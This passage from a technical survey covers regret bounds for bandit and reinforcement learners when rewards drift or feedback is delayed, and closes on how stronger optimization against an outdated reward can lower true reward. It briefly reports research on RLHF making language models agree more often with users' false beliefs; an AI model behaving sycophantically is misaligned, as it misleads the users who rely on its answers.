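This equals 2 when an episode has a single step and approaches $2/(1-\gamma)$ as episodes get longer, which agrees with the bounds above. Their full bound also has terms for incomplete training and for errors in forecasting future values.

### When the feedback itself arrives late

A learner that updates at every step can still act on old information if its feedback arrives late. An online bookseller, for example, may wait weeks to find out whether a customer read a recommended book.

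Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that the cost of such a delay depends on whether the rewards can change. If they are random draws from a fixed distribution, late feedback is as accurate as fresh feedback, and the delay only adds a term to the regret. If they can change arbitrarily, the delay multiplies the regret bound. The method behind this second result runs several copies of an ordinary learner in rotation, so that each copy has received feedback on its last choice before it chooses again. A delay of $d$ steps requires $d+1$ copies, each of which acts in only one of every $d+1$ steps. If an ordinary learner's regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the copies together have a regret of about

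$$(d+1)\sqrt{\frac{T}{d+1}} = \sqrt{(d+1)T},$$

so a delay of 99 steps makes the bound ten times as large. More than a decade later, *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) describes the same contrast. For fixed distributions, the added cost depends on the number of missing observations, and for arbitrary losses it also grows with the length of the period.

Those results concern static regret. For dynamic regret, Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, show that a delay can make learning impossible. If the rewards change abruptly every $d$ steps and feedback takes $d$ steps to arrive, every observation is obsolete on arrival. Each of the $T/d$ changes costs about $d$ steps of reward, and the total loss is proportional to $T$. More generally, with $K$ actions and $\Gamma$ changes, they prove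 that any learner relying only on the delayed rewards can face a regret of at least the order of

$$\min\left\{T,\ \sqrt{K(\Gamma+1)T} + (\Gamma+1)d\right\}.$$

The last term adds the full delay for each stretch between changes. In the running example, the loss after a jump has the same form, with the lag in place of the delay.

A learner can avoid most of this loss by using early signals. The bookseller learns immediately whether a customer downloads the book. Vernade and colleagues assume that the chance of a download changes with the book's popularity, while the chance that someone who has downloaded the book will read it stays the same. Their learner estimates the download chance from recent downloads and the reading chance from all the delayed reports. The delay then adds a single term to the regret bound, the delay multiplied by the number of possible signals, however often popularity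 changes. The rest of the bound grows as $T^{2/3}$, faster than the $\sqrt{T}$ in the lower bound for learners without signals, so the method has the better guarantee only if delays are long enough or changes frequent enough.

The simulations ran for 8,000 steps, with four actions that led to three possible signals, and the best action changed at steps 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000. They covered delays of 100, 500 and 1,000 steps, with results averaged over 50 runs for each. The two methods that used signals had lower regret than the ordinary bandit methods at every delay. With long delays, regret grew in proportion to time even for a learner that ignored the signals but knew when the changes occurred and restarted at each one. At a delay of 1,000, waiting takes up 1,000 steps in each of the four stretches, or half the run.

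The signals help only while they predict the reward. Vernade and colleagues also tested cases in which, on some steps, the signal was random and the reward depended directly on the action. In one test with constant rewards and no delay, this happened on 30% of steps, which changed the best action. An ordinary bandit method found that action, but the signal-based learner kept accumulating regret. With changing rewards and a delay of 500, the signal-based learner still did much better than the ordinary methods when such steps were rare. When they made up half of all steps, none of the methods solved the problem.

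Other researchers have studied delays in online convex optimization. The learner chooses a point, such as a division of a budget among several uses, and then incurs a loss set by a bowl-shaped function that may change at every step. It improves by using the function's gradient to move downhill. The dynamic comparator is any sequence of points, and its path length $P_T$ is the total distance it moves. Without delays, the best achievable regret is on the order of $\sqrt{T(P_T+1)}$.

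Wan, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Non-stationary Online Convex Optimization with Arbitrary Delays*, prove that gradients arriving up to $d$ steps late raise this to

$$\sqrt{dT(P_T+1)}.$$

The delay thus multiplies the path length inside a square root. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Once the delay exceeds roughly $T/(P_T+1)$, they show, the regret can be proportional to $T$. That threshold is about the time the comparator takes to move one unit of distance, so it resembles the condition in which bandit feedback is always obsolete.

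Their proof contains a counting step similar to the one behind $2LV_T$. When gradients arrive out of order, the algorithm may use one that belongs to an earlier or later position of the comparator. The two positions are less than $d$ steps apart, so the sum over all steps counts each movement at most $2d$ times, which gives a term of $2dP_T$. If gradients arrive in order, this mismatch disappears and the bound depends on the average delay instead of the longest. To avoid needing the path length in advance, Wan and colleagues run many copies of the algorithm with different step sizes and give more weight to those that have done well on the feedback received so far.

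Qiu, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret*, remove the requirement that feedback arrive in order. Their learner also needs no advance limit on how far the comparator moves or how large the chosen values can get. It treats missing feedback as a cost of changing its decision, so it moves cautiously when many gradients are outstanding and more freely once they arrive. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the main term of its regret is

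$$\sqrt{(M^2 + MP_T)(T + d_{\text{tot}})},$$

where $M$ is the comparator's greatest distance from the origin and $d_{\text{tot}}$ is the sum of all the delays.

Using the total delay helps most when only a few gradients arrive very late. Suppose that over 10,000 steps, ten gradients each arrive 1,000 steps late and the rest arrive on time. The total delay is 10,000, while the longest delay multiplied by the number of steps is 10 million. Using the total delay instead makes the square root about 22 times smaller. A separate term still multiplies the path length by the largest number of gradients outstanding at once, which is at most ten here.

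## The least loss any learner can guarantee when rewards drift

The $2LV_T$ bound on the loss from an old reward assumes that the policy was optimized against the exact old reward. A learner that sees only noisy payouts has to average many of them to estimate the reward, but the older payouts may reflect a reward that has since changed. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi worked out how much loss this causes for the best possible learner under the least favorable drift.

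### The best length of memory

Suppose a learner estimates the rewards of $K$ actions from the last $w$ steps and tries all the actions about equally often. Each estimate then averages about $w/K$ observed rewards. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, an average of $n$ of them has a typical error of at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$, so noise adds regret on the order of $\sqrt{K/w}$ per step, or $T\sqrt{K/w}$ over $T$ steps.

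Drift adds a second cost. A payout in the window differs from the current reward, apart from noise, by at most the sum of the changes since. Adding up over all steps counts each change at most $w$ times, as with a lagged reward, so drift costs on the order of $wV_T$. The total is on the order of

$$T\sqrt{\frac{K}{w}} + wV_T.$$

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. Up to a constant factor, the sum is smallest when the terms are equal, which gives

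$$w = K^{1/3}\left(\frac{T}{V_T}\right)^{2/3} \quad\text{and a loss on the order of}\quad (KV_T)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

In the running example, with two answer styles, 1,000 days, a budget of 0.4 and one noisy payout a day, the best window is about 230 days. If the budget were eight times as large, the best window would be a quarter as long and the loss would double. If the period were eight times as long and the budget stayed the same, the total loss would quadruple, so the loss per day would halve. If the budget grows in proportion to the period, the loss per day doesn't fall.

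This calculation leaves out what the learner loses by trying bad actions. A good learner can limit that loss to the order of $\sqrt{Kw}$ per window. Over $T/w$ windows, the total is of order $T\sqrt{K/w}$, the same as the loss from noise.

### Why no learner can do better

To prove that this rate is the best possible, Besbes and colleagues construct a family of reward histories on which no learner can do better. They divide the period into batches of $b$ steps. In each batch, one action has an average reward of $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ and all the others have $\tfrac12$. They pick the good action at random at the start of each batch, so nothing learned in earlier batches helps. Their illustration has four batches of 16 steps, and the good action has an average reward of 0.75.

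It takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ tosses to tell a coin that lands heads with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ from a fair one. Finding one such coin among $K$ takes about $K$ times as many. If $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{K/b}$, a batch of $b$ rounds ends before the learner can be reasonably sure which action is good. The learner therefore chooses wrong actions for much of the batch and loses on the order of $\varepsilon b = \sqrt{Kb}$. Over $T/b$ batches, these losses add up to $T\sqrt{K/b}$.

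Shorter batches increase this loss, but they also use more of the budget. Each new draw moves rewards by at most $\varepsilon$, so the total variation is at most about

$$\frac{\varepsilon T}{b} = \frac{\sqrt K\, T}{b^{3/2}}.$$

Setting this equal to $V_T$ gives $b = K^{1/3}(T/V_T)^{2/3}$, which is also the best window length. The loss is then on the order of $(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, the same as for the best window. Every learner loses at least a constant multiple of this amount on some history within the budget.

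Most histories are easier than those in the construction, where, with a fixed budget, the number of batches grows as $T^{1/3}$ and the good action's lead shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$. If the rewards change only a fixed number of times, however large the changes are, learners can keep the loss to the order of $\sqrt T$. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, that is a loss of 1,000, compared with 10,000 for the construction.

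### Rexp3, a learner that restarts on a schedule

Besbes and colleagues also give a learner, Rexp3, that nearly reaches the lower bound. It repeatedly runs an older learner called Exp3, which has low static regret even if the rewards change arbitrarily. Rexp3 works as follows:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. At each step, compute each action's share of the total weight, multiply it by $1-\gamma$ and add $\gamma/K$. Choose an action at random with the resulting probabilities. The small number $\gamma$ ensures that every action gets tried occasionally.
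3. Divide the payout by the probability of the chosen action. An action chosen a quarter of the time is credited with four times its payout, which makes up for the steps on which it gets no credit.
4. Multiply the chosen action's weight by $e^{\gamma x/K}$, where $x$ is the credited payout.
5. After $b$ steps, discard all the weights and start again.

The restart length is

$$b = (K\log K)^{1/3}\left(\frac{T}{V_T}\right)^{2/3},$$

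rounded up. With two actions, 5,000 steps and a budget of 3, Rexp3 restarts every 157 steps.

The proof of its guarantee splits the loss in each batch into two parts. One part is the reward lost by playing the batch's best fixed action instead of the best action at each step. Let $V_j$ be the variation within batch $j$. If another action were ever more than $2V_j$ ahead of the best fixed action, it would be ahead throughout the batch, so the fixed action wouldn't be the best one. This part of the loss is therefore at most $2V_j$ per step and $2bV_j$ per batch. Because the $V_j$ sum to at most the budget $V_T$ for the whole period, the total over all batches is at most $2bV_T$.

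The other part is what Exp3 loses to the best fixed action. An earlier theorem bounds this by about $2.6\sqrt{bK\log K}$ per batch. With $T/b$ batches, plus one more in case the last is incomplete, the total is

$$\text{dynamic regret} \le 2.6\sqrt{K\log K}\left(\frac{T}{\sqrt b}+\sqrt b\right) + 2bV_T.$$

With the restart length above, this is on the order of $(V_T K\log K)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, which exceeds the lower bound only by a constant factor and a power of $\log K$. The same argument works if Exp3 is replaced by any other learner whose static regret grows as $\sqrt T$.

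The constants make the guarantee weak over short periods. With two actions, the theorem requires a budget of at least 0.5. With that budget, the bound over 1,000 days is about 450, but in the jump version of the running example, an assistant that chose the worse style every day would lose only 400. Over 100,000 days with the same budget, the bound is about 9,000, or 0.09 a day.

Besbes and colleagues simulated Rexp3 with two actions, random payouts of 0 or 1, and average rewards that followed their slow or compressed wave pattern. They varied the period from 3,000 to 40,000 steps and averaged the regret over 20,000 runs per case. Rexp3 soon favored the better action after each reversal, but it kept trying the worse action and never quite matched the comparator.

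To measure how regret grows with $T$, they plotted log regret against $\log T$, where the slope of a straight line gives the power of $T$. With a constant budget of 3, the theoretical slope is 0.67, and they measured 0.70. They then let the budget grow as $3T^\beta$, for which the predicted slope is $(2+\beta)/3$.

| Growth of the budget ($\beta$) | Predicted slope | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|
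| 0 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The measured slope rises by 0.30 from the first row to the last, as predicted, but every measurement is 0.03 to 0.09 above its predicted value. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits the size of the regret, not its growth over a particular range of periods. The last row is also a poor test because the theorem only covers budgets up to $T/2$ when there are two actions, and $3T^{0.9}$ exceeds this for any $T$ below about 60 million steps.

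### Actions described by features

In many applications, the number of actions is too large for a learner to estimate each one separately. In a linear bandit, every payout reveals something about the shared vector of tastes, so the loss depends on the number of features $d$ instead of the number of actions. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, prove that any learner can face a loss of at least the order of

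$$d^{2/3}P_T^{1/3}T^{2/3},$$

where $P_T$ is the path length of the taste vector. They again use batches. At the start of each one, every coordinate of the taste vector becomes either plus or minus $\sqrt{d/4b}$, which is too small for the learner to determine the signs in $b$ steps. Each batch costs the learner on the order of $d\sqrt b$, and the path length allows batches as short as $(dT/P_T)^{2/3}$ steps.

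Several groups published matching guarantees for learners that used windows, restarts or gradual discounting, but their proofs were flawed. The proofs assumed that old payouts can distort the estimated taste vector by no more than the vector itself has moved. That holds if the actions' feature vectors all lie along perpendicular directions, but not in general. Wei and Luo (2021) report in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* that the corrected guarantees are on the order of $P_T^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. For a path length of 1 over 10,000 steps, ignoring constants and features, this is 1,000 instead of 464. The correction weakened the proven guarantees but did not show that these learners actually lose more.

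If the available actions never change, restarting a learner with low static regret still achieves the better rate, by the same argument as for Rexp3. As long as tastes change little during a batch, one action stays close to the best throughout. The argument fails if the available actions change, as a website's advertisements do, because no fixed action is then a good comparator for the batch.

In July 2026, Hu and colleagues proved the better rate for changing sets of actions, provided that the learner knows $P_T$. Within a batch, they treat the taste vector as fixed at its starting value. If no feature vector is longer than 1, this makes each predicted reward wrong by at most $P_j$, the distance that the taste vector moves during the batch. Other researchers had already built learners for linear models that are slightly wrong. If the predictions are off by at most $\varepsilon$, such a learner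 loses on the order of $\sqrt b + b\varepsilon$ over $b$ steps, compared with the best available action of each step. Replacing $\varepsilon$ with $P_j$ and adding up the batches gives

$$\frac{T}{\sqrt b} + bP_T,$$

which is the same balance between noise and drift as before.

The learner doesn't know $P_j$ for any particular batch, so Hu and colleagues run several copies, each tuned to an error twice as large as the one before, while a master algorithm shifts its choices toward the copies that earn the most reward. The dependence on the number of features, $d$, isn't settled. Their upper bound for general sets of actions grows as $d^{5/6}$, while Cheung and colleagues' lower bound grows as $d^{2/3}$.

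A learner may know only that nearby actions have similar rewards (a Lipschitz condition), for example when it sets a price between 0 and 1. Trying only a grid of $K$ prices then adds a loss on the order of $T/K$. Choosing $K$ to balance this loss against $(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ gives a rate of $V_T^{1/4}T^{3/4}$.

### Rewards with little noise

If a learner saw the exact reward of each action it took, it wouldn't need to average repeated observations, but it would still lose value because an action it hasn't tried recently may have improved. Suppose it checks all $K$ actions every $b$ steps and otherwise takes the one that did best in the last check. It loses up to $KT/b$ from the checks and up to $2bV_T$ from acting on their results. Choosing $b$ to minimize the sum of these bounds gives a loss on the order of $\sqrt{KTV_T}$, which grows more slowly with time than the rate for noisy rewards.

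In an October 2026 paper, Zhang determines the best achievable rate for every level of noise. Let $Q$ be a limit on the total noise, defined as the sum over all steps of the largest variance of any action's payout. If the learner knows both $Q$ and $V_T$, then apart from a logarithmic factor, the smallest loss that it can guarantee is on the order of

$$K + \sqrt{KQ} + (KQV_TT)^{1/3} + \sqrt{KT}\,\min\{V_T, \sqrt{V_T}\},$$

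or $T$ if that is smaller. The terms are the costs of trying every action once, estimating fixed rewards, estimating drifting rewards, and checking for improvements. The variance of a payout between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, so $Q$ is at most $T/4$. At that level, the third term is on the order of $(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, as in the theory of Besbes and colleagues.

For example, with two actions, 10,000 steps and a budget of 1, and ignoring constants, the third term is about 370 if the rewards are as noisy as possible and about 80 if their standard deviation is 0.05. The loss from checking is 141 in both cases, so it is the larger term in the low-noise case.

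For budgets below 1, the learner loses less reward on each check. It can drop actions that start too far behind to catch up, and without noise, it loses at most $4V_T$ on a check of any remaining action. That is why the last term then contains $V_T$ instead of $\sqrt{V_T}$. With noise, Zhang's method first samples the actions until it finds an interval that will contain the average rewards of all the remaining ones. It then clips payouts far outside the interval, which reduces the loss from each later restart.

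### Learning without knowing the budget

All these methods use $V_T$ to set the length of their memory, but a developer rarely knows how much people's tastes will change. Cheung and colleagues show that if a linear bandit learner with a sliding window assumes a budget of about 1, its regret bound grows as $V_TT^{2/3}$ instead of $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. The bound therefore guarantees nothing useful once the actual budget reaches about $T^{1/3}$.

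One proposed method learns the window length. It divides the period into blocks, and a second bandit algorithm picks each block's window length from a short list, using the block's total reward as feedback. This second algorithm gets only one observation per block, so it learns slowly, and the best bounds for this approach include an additional term on the order of $T^{3/4}$.

Wei and Luo avoid this term by testing for changes. Their method, MASTER, works with any base learner that reports an optimistic estimate, a number that is very likely to be at least the best available reward as long as the rewards don't change. Many standard learners compute one anyway. They add a margin to each action's average payout, with larger margins for actions they have rarely tried, and choose the action with the highest total. MASTER runs as follows:

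1. Begin with a block of one step, and double the block length each time a block ends without an alarm.
2. Divide each block into intervals of every shorter power-of-two length. On each interval, schedule a fresh copy of the base learner with a probability that is lower for shorter intervals. A block of 1,024 steps contains 64 intervals of 16 steps. Each gets a copy with probability 1/8, so about eight such copies run.
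3. At each step, let the copy with the shortest scheduled interval choose the action and learn from the payout, while all the others pause.
4. When a copy finishes, compare its average payout with the lowest optimistic estimate reported since the block began. If the payout is higher by more than a set margin, some action must have improved, so raise an alarm.
5. After every step, also compare the average optimistic estimate in the block with the average payout. If the payouts fall short by more than the base learner's own guarantee allows, raise an alarm.
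6. After an alarm, discard everything and return to a block of one step.

The fresh copies look for improvements. A learner that has been running for a long time rarely tries actions that once looked bad, so it can miss when one of them becomes the best. A new copy tries every action again. The copies run for different lengths of time because smaller changes take longer to detect.

Leaving out logarithms and the number of actions, MASTER guarantees a loss on the order of

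$$\min\left\{\sqrt{NT},\ V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3} + \sqrt T\right\},$$

where $N$ is the number of stretches during which the rewards stay constant. It doesn't need to know $N$ or $V_T$. Fixed windows and scheduled restarts had achieved at best $N^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ even with $N$ known. Wei and Luo prove the guarantee for ordinary, contextual and linear bandits, among others. Wang (2022), in *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback*, adds continuous choices such as prices, if the reward is a smooth curve with a single well-defined peak. He builds a base learner that estimates the slope of the curve from pairs of nearby choices and moves uphill.

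In practice, MASTER's alarms almost never go off. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, point out that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the differences the tests measure can't exceed 1, but the margins contain large constants and logarithms. For a period of a million steps, the margins are at least about 15 for the test that looks for improvements and 5 for the other. The paper proves that neither test can raise an alarm unless the period is at least 1.24 billion steps long. With the settings Wei and Luo give for a two-armed bandit, the minimum is 143 billion. The regret bound exceeds $T$, and so guarantees nothing, until the period reaches about $4\times10^{14}$ steps.

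Over realistic periods, MASTER therefore behaves like a learner that restarts at random. In Gerogiannis and colleagues' simulations of bandits with occasional jumps, learners that used standard statistical tests to detect changes consistently did better. But Zhang notes that the guarantees for such learners usually require the changes to be large enough or far enough apart. He adds that Suk and Kpotufe's method, which reacts only to significant shifts, achieves the $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ rate for ordinary bandits without knowing the budget.

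### The price of adapting

MASTER's guarantee includes a $\sqrt T$ term even if the rewards never change. With noisy rewards, no learner can avoid this term in the worst case. Without noise, a learner that knows the rewards are fixed can try each action once, keep the best and lose at most $K$ in total. Zhang examines whether a learner without this knowledge can do as well.

In his example, one action always pays $\tfrac12$ and the other $K-1$ actions pay $\tfrac12-g$. At an unknown time, one of the worse actions may rise to $\tfrac12+g$ and stay there. Each check of a worse action costs $g$. A learner that is willing to lose $r$ on checks over the whole period can make $r/g$ of them, so it checks any particular action about once every $g(K-1)T/r$ steps. An improvement can go unnoticed for that long, at a cost of $g$ per step. The loss after a change is therefore on the order of

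$$\frac{g^2(K-1)T}{r}.$$

With two actions, $g = 0.25$ and 10,000 steps, ten checks add 2.5 to the regret if nothing changes, but a missed improvement can add about 250. A hundred checks add 25 and reduce the regret from a missed improvement to about 25. Further checks would add more regret than they prevent. Zhang proves that no learner can improve on this tradeoff by more than a constant factor.

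Therefore, when rewards are free of noise, no single learner can match, for every budget, the best rate possible when that budget is known. For some histories, its loss must exceed that rate by a factor that grows at least as fast as $(T/K)^{1/4}$. The constant in Zhang's proof is 1/128, so the proven factor exceeds 1 only when $T/K$ is above about 270 million. It is still unknown whether a learner can benefit from low noise without knowing either $Q$ or $V_T$.

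### Tasks in which the state changes

In a Markov decision process, a learner has to estimate transition probabilities as well as rewards. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, give each a separate budget for how much it can change. The reward budget $B_r$ is the sum, over all steps, of the largest change in reward for any action in any state. The transition budget $B_p$ is the corresponding sum for the total change in an action's next-state probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from one state to another counts as 0.02, because one probability falls by 0.01 and the other rises by the same amount.

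The task continues without resets. At each step, the comparator earns the best long-run average reward that the current rewards and transitions would allow. The loss depends on the diameter $D$, the expected number of steps the fastest route takes between the two states that are hardest to connect.

A sliding window, which works well for bandits, can fail here. The payouts and transitions in the window come from different dates, and together they can suggest that some states are almost unreachable, although the learner could have reached them easily at any single date. Cheung and colleagues show that the estimated diameter can grow as large as the window itself. Their solution is to treat a wider range of transition probabilities as plausible, so that the range includes some under which every state is easy to reach. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, their learner loses at most on the order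 of

$$D\,(B_r+B_p)^{1/4}\,S^{2/3}A^{1/2}\,T^{3/4},$$

and a second version achieves the same bound without knowing the budgets.

Many tasks consist of separate episodes instead, such as a series of games. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, propose a learner for this case that restarts on a schedule, as Rexp3 does. RestartQ-UCB doesn't estimate transition probabilities. It directly learns the value of each action in each state, meaning the total reward expected from there to the end of the episode:

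1. Divide the episodes into groups of equal size, called epochs.
2. At the start of each epoch, erase all records and set every value to the highest possible, which is the number of steps left in the episode.
3. At each step, take the action with the highest value, then record the reward and the next state.
4. Once there are enough new records, recompute the action's value from its average reward and the average value of the states that followed.
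5. Add a bonus that shrinks as the records accumulate, and a further bonus for the drift expected within the epoch. This keeps the values optimistic, so the learner continues to try actions that it knows little about.

Let $V$ be the combined budget for rewards and transitions and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. According to *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the number of epochs is

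$$\frac{V^{2/3}\,T^{1/3}}{(SA)^{1/3}H^{2/3}}.$$

The number of epochs matches the number of batches in Rexp3, with $SA$ state–action pairs in place of $K$ actions, except for a factor for episode length and a logarithm. With 10 states, two actions, 10-step episodes, a budget of 10 and 100,000 total steps, the learner runs about 17 epochs of 585 episodes each.

Mao and colleagues also proved the first lower bounds for drifting Markov decision processes. The table compares the main guarantees for episodic tasks, omitting logarithmic factors.

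| Result | Order of the loss | Needs to know the budget |
|---|---|---|
| RestartQ-UCB (Mao and colleagues) | $(SAV)^{1/3}HT^{2/3}$ | Yes |
| Version with a learned restart schedule (Mao and colleagues) | $(SAV)^{1/3}HT^{2/3} + H^{3/4}T^{3/4}$ | No |
| MASTER (Wei and Luo) | $(SAV)^{1/3}H^{5/3}T^{2/3}$ | No |
| Lower bound for any learner (Mao and colleagues) | $(SAV)^{1/3}H^{2/3}T^{2/3}$ | – |

The powers of $V$ and $T$ are the same as for bandits, so moving between states adds factors for the number of states and the episode length without changing how the loss grows over time. RestartQ-UCB is within a factor of $H^{1/3}$ of the lower bound. In Mao and colleagues' simulations, it earned about as much as a leading earlier method with 0.18% of the computing time. But *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports a significant gap between the method's theory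 and its measured performance. Each restart erases everything the learner has learned, even though most tasks have some structure it could keep using.

Correcting the old solution after a change can take about as long as solving the task from scratch. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) consider the smallest possible change to a task, which moves probability from one next state to another for a single action in a single state. Such a change can alter the best action in almost every other state. They prove that, in the worst case, keeping even an approximate value of the best policy up to date takes time nearly proportional to $SAH$ per change, where $SAH$ is the number of combinations of state, action and step in the task.

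Papadimitriou and Peng's proof relies on the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture that, for the hardest logical puzzles of a standard type, no algorithm is much faster than trying every combination. The proof also concerns specially constructed tasks, and they describe it as a warning sign rather than a final verdict. Adding a new action takes much less time than changing an existing one. The time needed to add an action depends only on the episode length and the desired accuracy, not on the number of states.

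## Whether optimizing harder against an outdated reward costs more

The $2D$ bound on the loss from an old reward applies to a greedy policy, one that always takes the action that was best under that reward. Language-model developers usually add a KL penalty, which keeps the policy from being fully greedy. A lighter penalty makes the policy follow the old reward more closely, which can raise or lower the true reward.

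Let $r_{\text{old}}$ be the rewards that the policy was trained on, $r_{\text{new}}$ the true rewards when it acts, and $\pi_0$ the reference policy. At optimization strength $\eta$, the policy that best trades the old reward against the penalty is

$$\pi_\eta(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\eta r_{\text{old}}(a)}}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{\eta r_{\text{old}}(b)}}.$$

As before, the old reward is exactly right for its date, so any harm comes from its age.

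### How the true reward changes with optimization strength

Differentiating this formula gives

$$\frac{d\pi_\eta(a)}{d\eta} = \pi_\eta(a)\,\bigl(r_{\text{old}}(a) - \bar r_{\text{old}}\bigr),$$

where $\bar r_{\text{old}}$ is the policy's average old reward. Actions with above-average old rewards gain probability and the others lose it. Multiplying by the current rewards and summing over actions gives the rate at which the true reward changes:

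$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\sum_a \pi_\eta(a)\,r_{\text{new}}(a) = \sum_a \pi_\eta(a)\bigl(r_{\text{old}}(a)-\bar r_{\text{old}}\bigr)r_{\text{new}}(a) = \text{Cov}_{\pi_\eta}(r_{\text{old}}, r_{\text{new}}).$$

The covariance is positive if actions with above-average old rewards tend to have above-average rewards now. It weights each action by its current probability, so actions the policy rarely takes hardly count. If the rewards haven't changed, the covariance is the variance of the old reward, which is never negative, so stronger optimization can't do harm.

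Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that the total change from the reference policy in the average of any property of a reply exactly equals the property's covariance with $e^{\eta r_{\text{old}}}$ under the reference policy, divided by the average of $e^{\eta r_{\text{old}}}$ under that policy. They use this formula to predict when training makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. If the property is the current reward, the formula determines whether training on the old reward was better than no training.

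A similar rule holds when a model learns by imitating a teacher model. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that the first small step toward the teacher changes the reward in proportion to a covariance. This covariance is negative, and the step lowers the reward, if the actions that the teacher favors more than the student does tend to be worse.

### Two actions

With two actions, the covariance is

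$$p(1-p)\,\bigl(r_{\text{old}}(1)-r_{\text{old}}(2)\bigr)\bigl(r_{\text{new}}(1)-r_{\text{new}}(2)\bigr),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the first. Its sign depends only on whether the same action is still better. Stronger optimization therefore either helps at every strength or hurts at every strength.

Suppose that, in the even version of the running example, the developer trains on the day-0 rewards and the reference policy gives short and long answers equally often. On day 300, short answers are worth 0.58 and long ones 0.42. On day 550, short answers are worth 0.48 and long ones 0.52.

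| Strength | Share of short answers | True reward, day 300 | True reward, day 550 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 88% | 0.561 | 0.485 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.577 | 0.481 |
| Infinite | 100% | 0.580 | 0.480 |

Weaker optimization reduces the harm on day 550 but can't turn it into a benefit. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) makes the same point about optimization that moves probability toward cases where the reward is wrong. Optimizing less strongly slows this movement, but reversing it requires some information about where those cases are.

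In both versions of the example, the strength of optimization doesn't change the total loss over the full 1,000 days, because short answers, long answers and every fixed mixture of them earn the same total reward. Stronger optimization only moves the loss from the early days to the late ones. If the assistant stayed in service after day 1,000 and the rewards stopped changing, it would lose 0.4 a day with only short answers and 0.2 a day with an equal mixture.

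### Three actions

With three or more actions, the same old reward can be useful at first and harmful later. Let $d(a) = r_{\text{new}}(a) - r_{\text{old}}(a)$ be the change in each action's reward. The covariance then splits into two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(r_{\text{old}}, r_{\text{new}}) = \text{Var}(r_{\text{old}}) + \text{Cov}(r_{\text{old}}, d).$$

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the old rewards under the current policy, which measures how widely they still differ among the actions it favors. The second part can't be more negative than $-\sigma$ times the standard deviation of $d$. All values of $d$ lie between $-D$ and $D$, so their standard deviation is at most $D$, and the true reward changes at a rate of at least

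$$\sigma(\sigma - D).$$

Further optimization can lower the true reward only once the remaining differences in old reward ($\sigma$) are no larger than the drift ($D$).

Suppose an assistant can give a chatty answer, a plain answer or a useless one. The old rewards were 1, 0.9 and 0 respectively. Users have since tired of chattiness, so the current rewards are 0.7, 0.9 and 0. The reference policy gives all three answers equally often.

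| Strength | Chatty, plain, useless | Average old reward | Spread $\sigma$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 44%, 40%, 16% | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 51%, 42%, 7% | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 4.5 | 61%, 39%, 1% | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 73%, 27%, 0% | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 88%, 12%, 0% | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Infinite | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 |

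Up to a strength of about 4.5, training mostly removes useless answers, which the old reward still ranks correctly. After that, the remaining answers differ almost only in whether they are chatty or plain, and the old reward ranks those incorrectly. The average old reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that number won't see the reversal.

The drift is 0.3 here, and $\sigma$ falls below 0.3 at a strength of about 1.5, so the guarantee ends well before the harm begins. A sharper version replaces $D$ with half the span of the change, which is 0.15 because only one reward moved, and extends the guarantee to a strength of about 3.2.

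Shapira and colleagues describe another way for the effect to reverse. Replies that show a behavior may score lower on average than those that don't, even though a few of them score extremely high. Weak optimization then makes the behavior rarer, while strong optimization concentrates on those few replies and makes it more common.

### A cap on the added loss

Raising the strength from any level to any higher one can lower the true reward by at most $2D$. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy at the lower strength and $\pi_2$ the policy at the higher one, and write $r(\pi)$ for a policy's average reward. The average old reward never falls as the strength rises, because its rate of change is a variance. Moving between old and current rewards changes any policy's average by at most $D$. Therefore

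$$r_{\text{new}}(\pi_2) \ge r_{\text{old}}(\pi_2) - D \ge r_{\text{old}}(\pi_1) - D \ge r_{\text{new}}(\pi_1) - 2D.$$

Using the span of the change instead of $2D$ in the same argument gives a tighter cap. In the three-action example, the span is 0.3 and the actual fall from the peak is 0.07.

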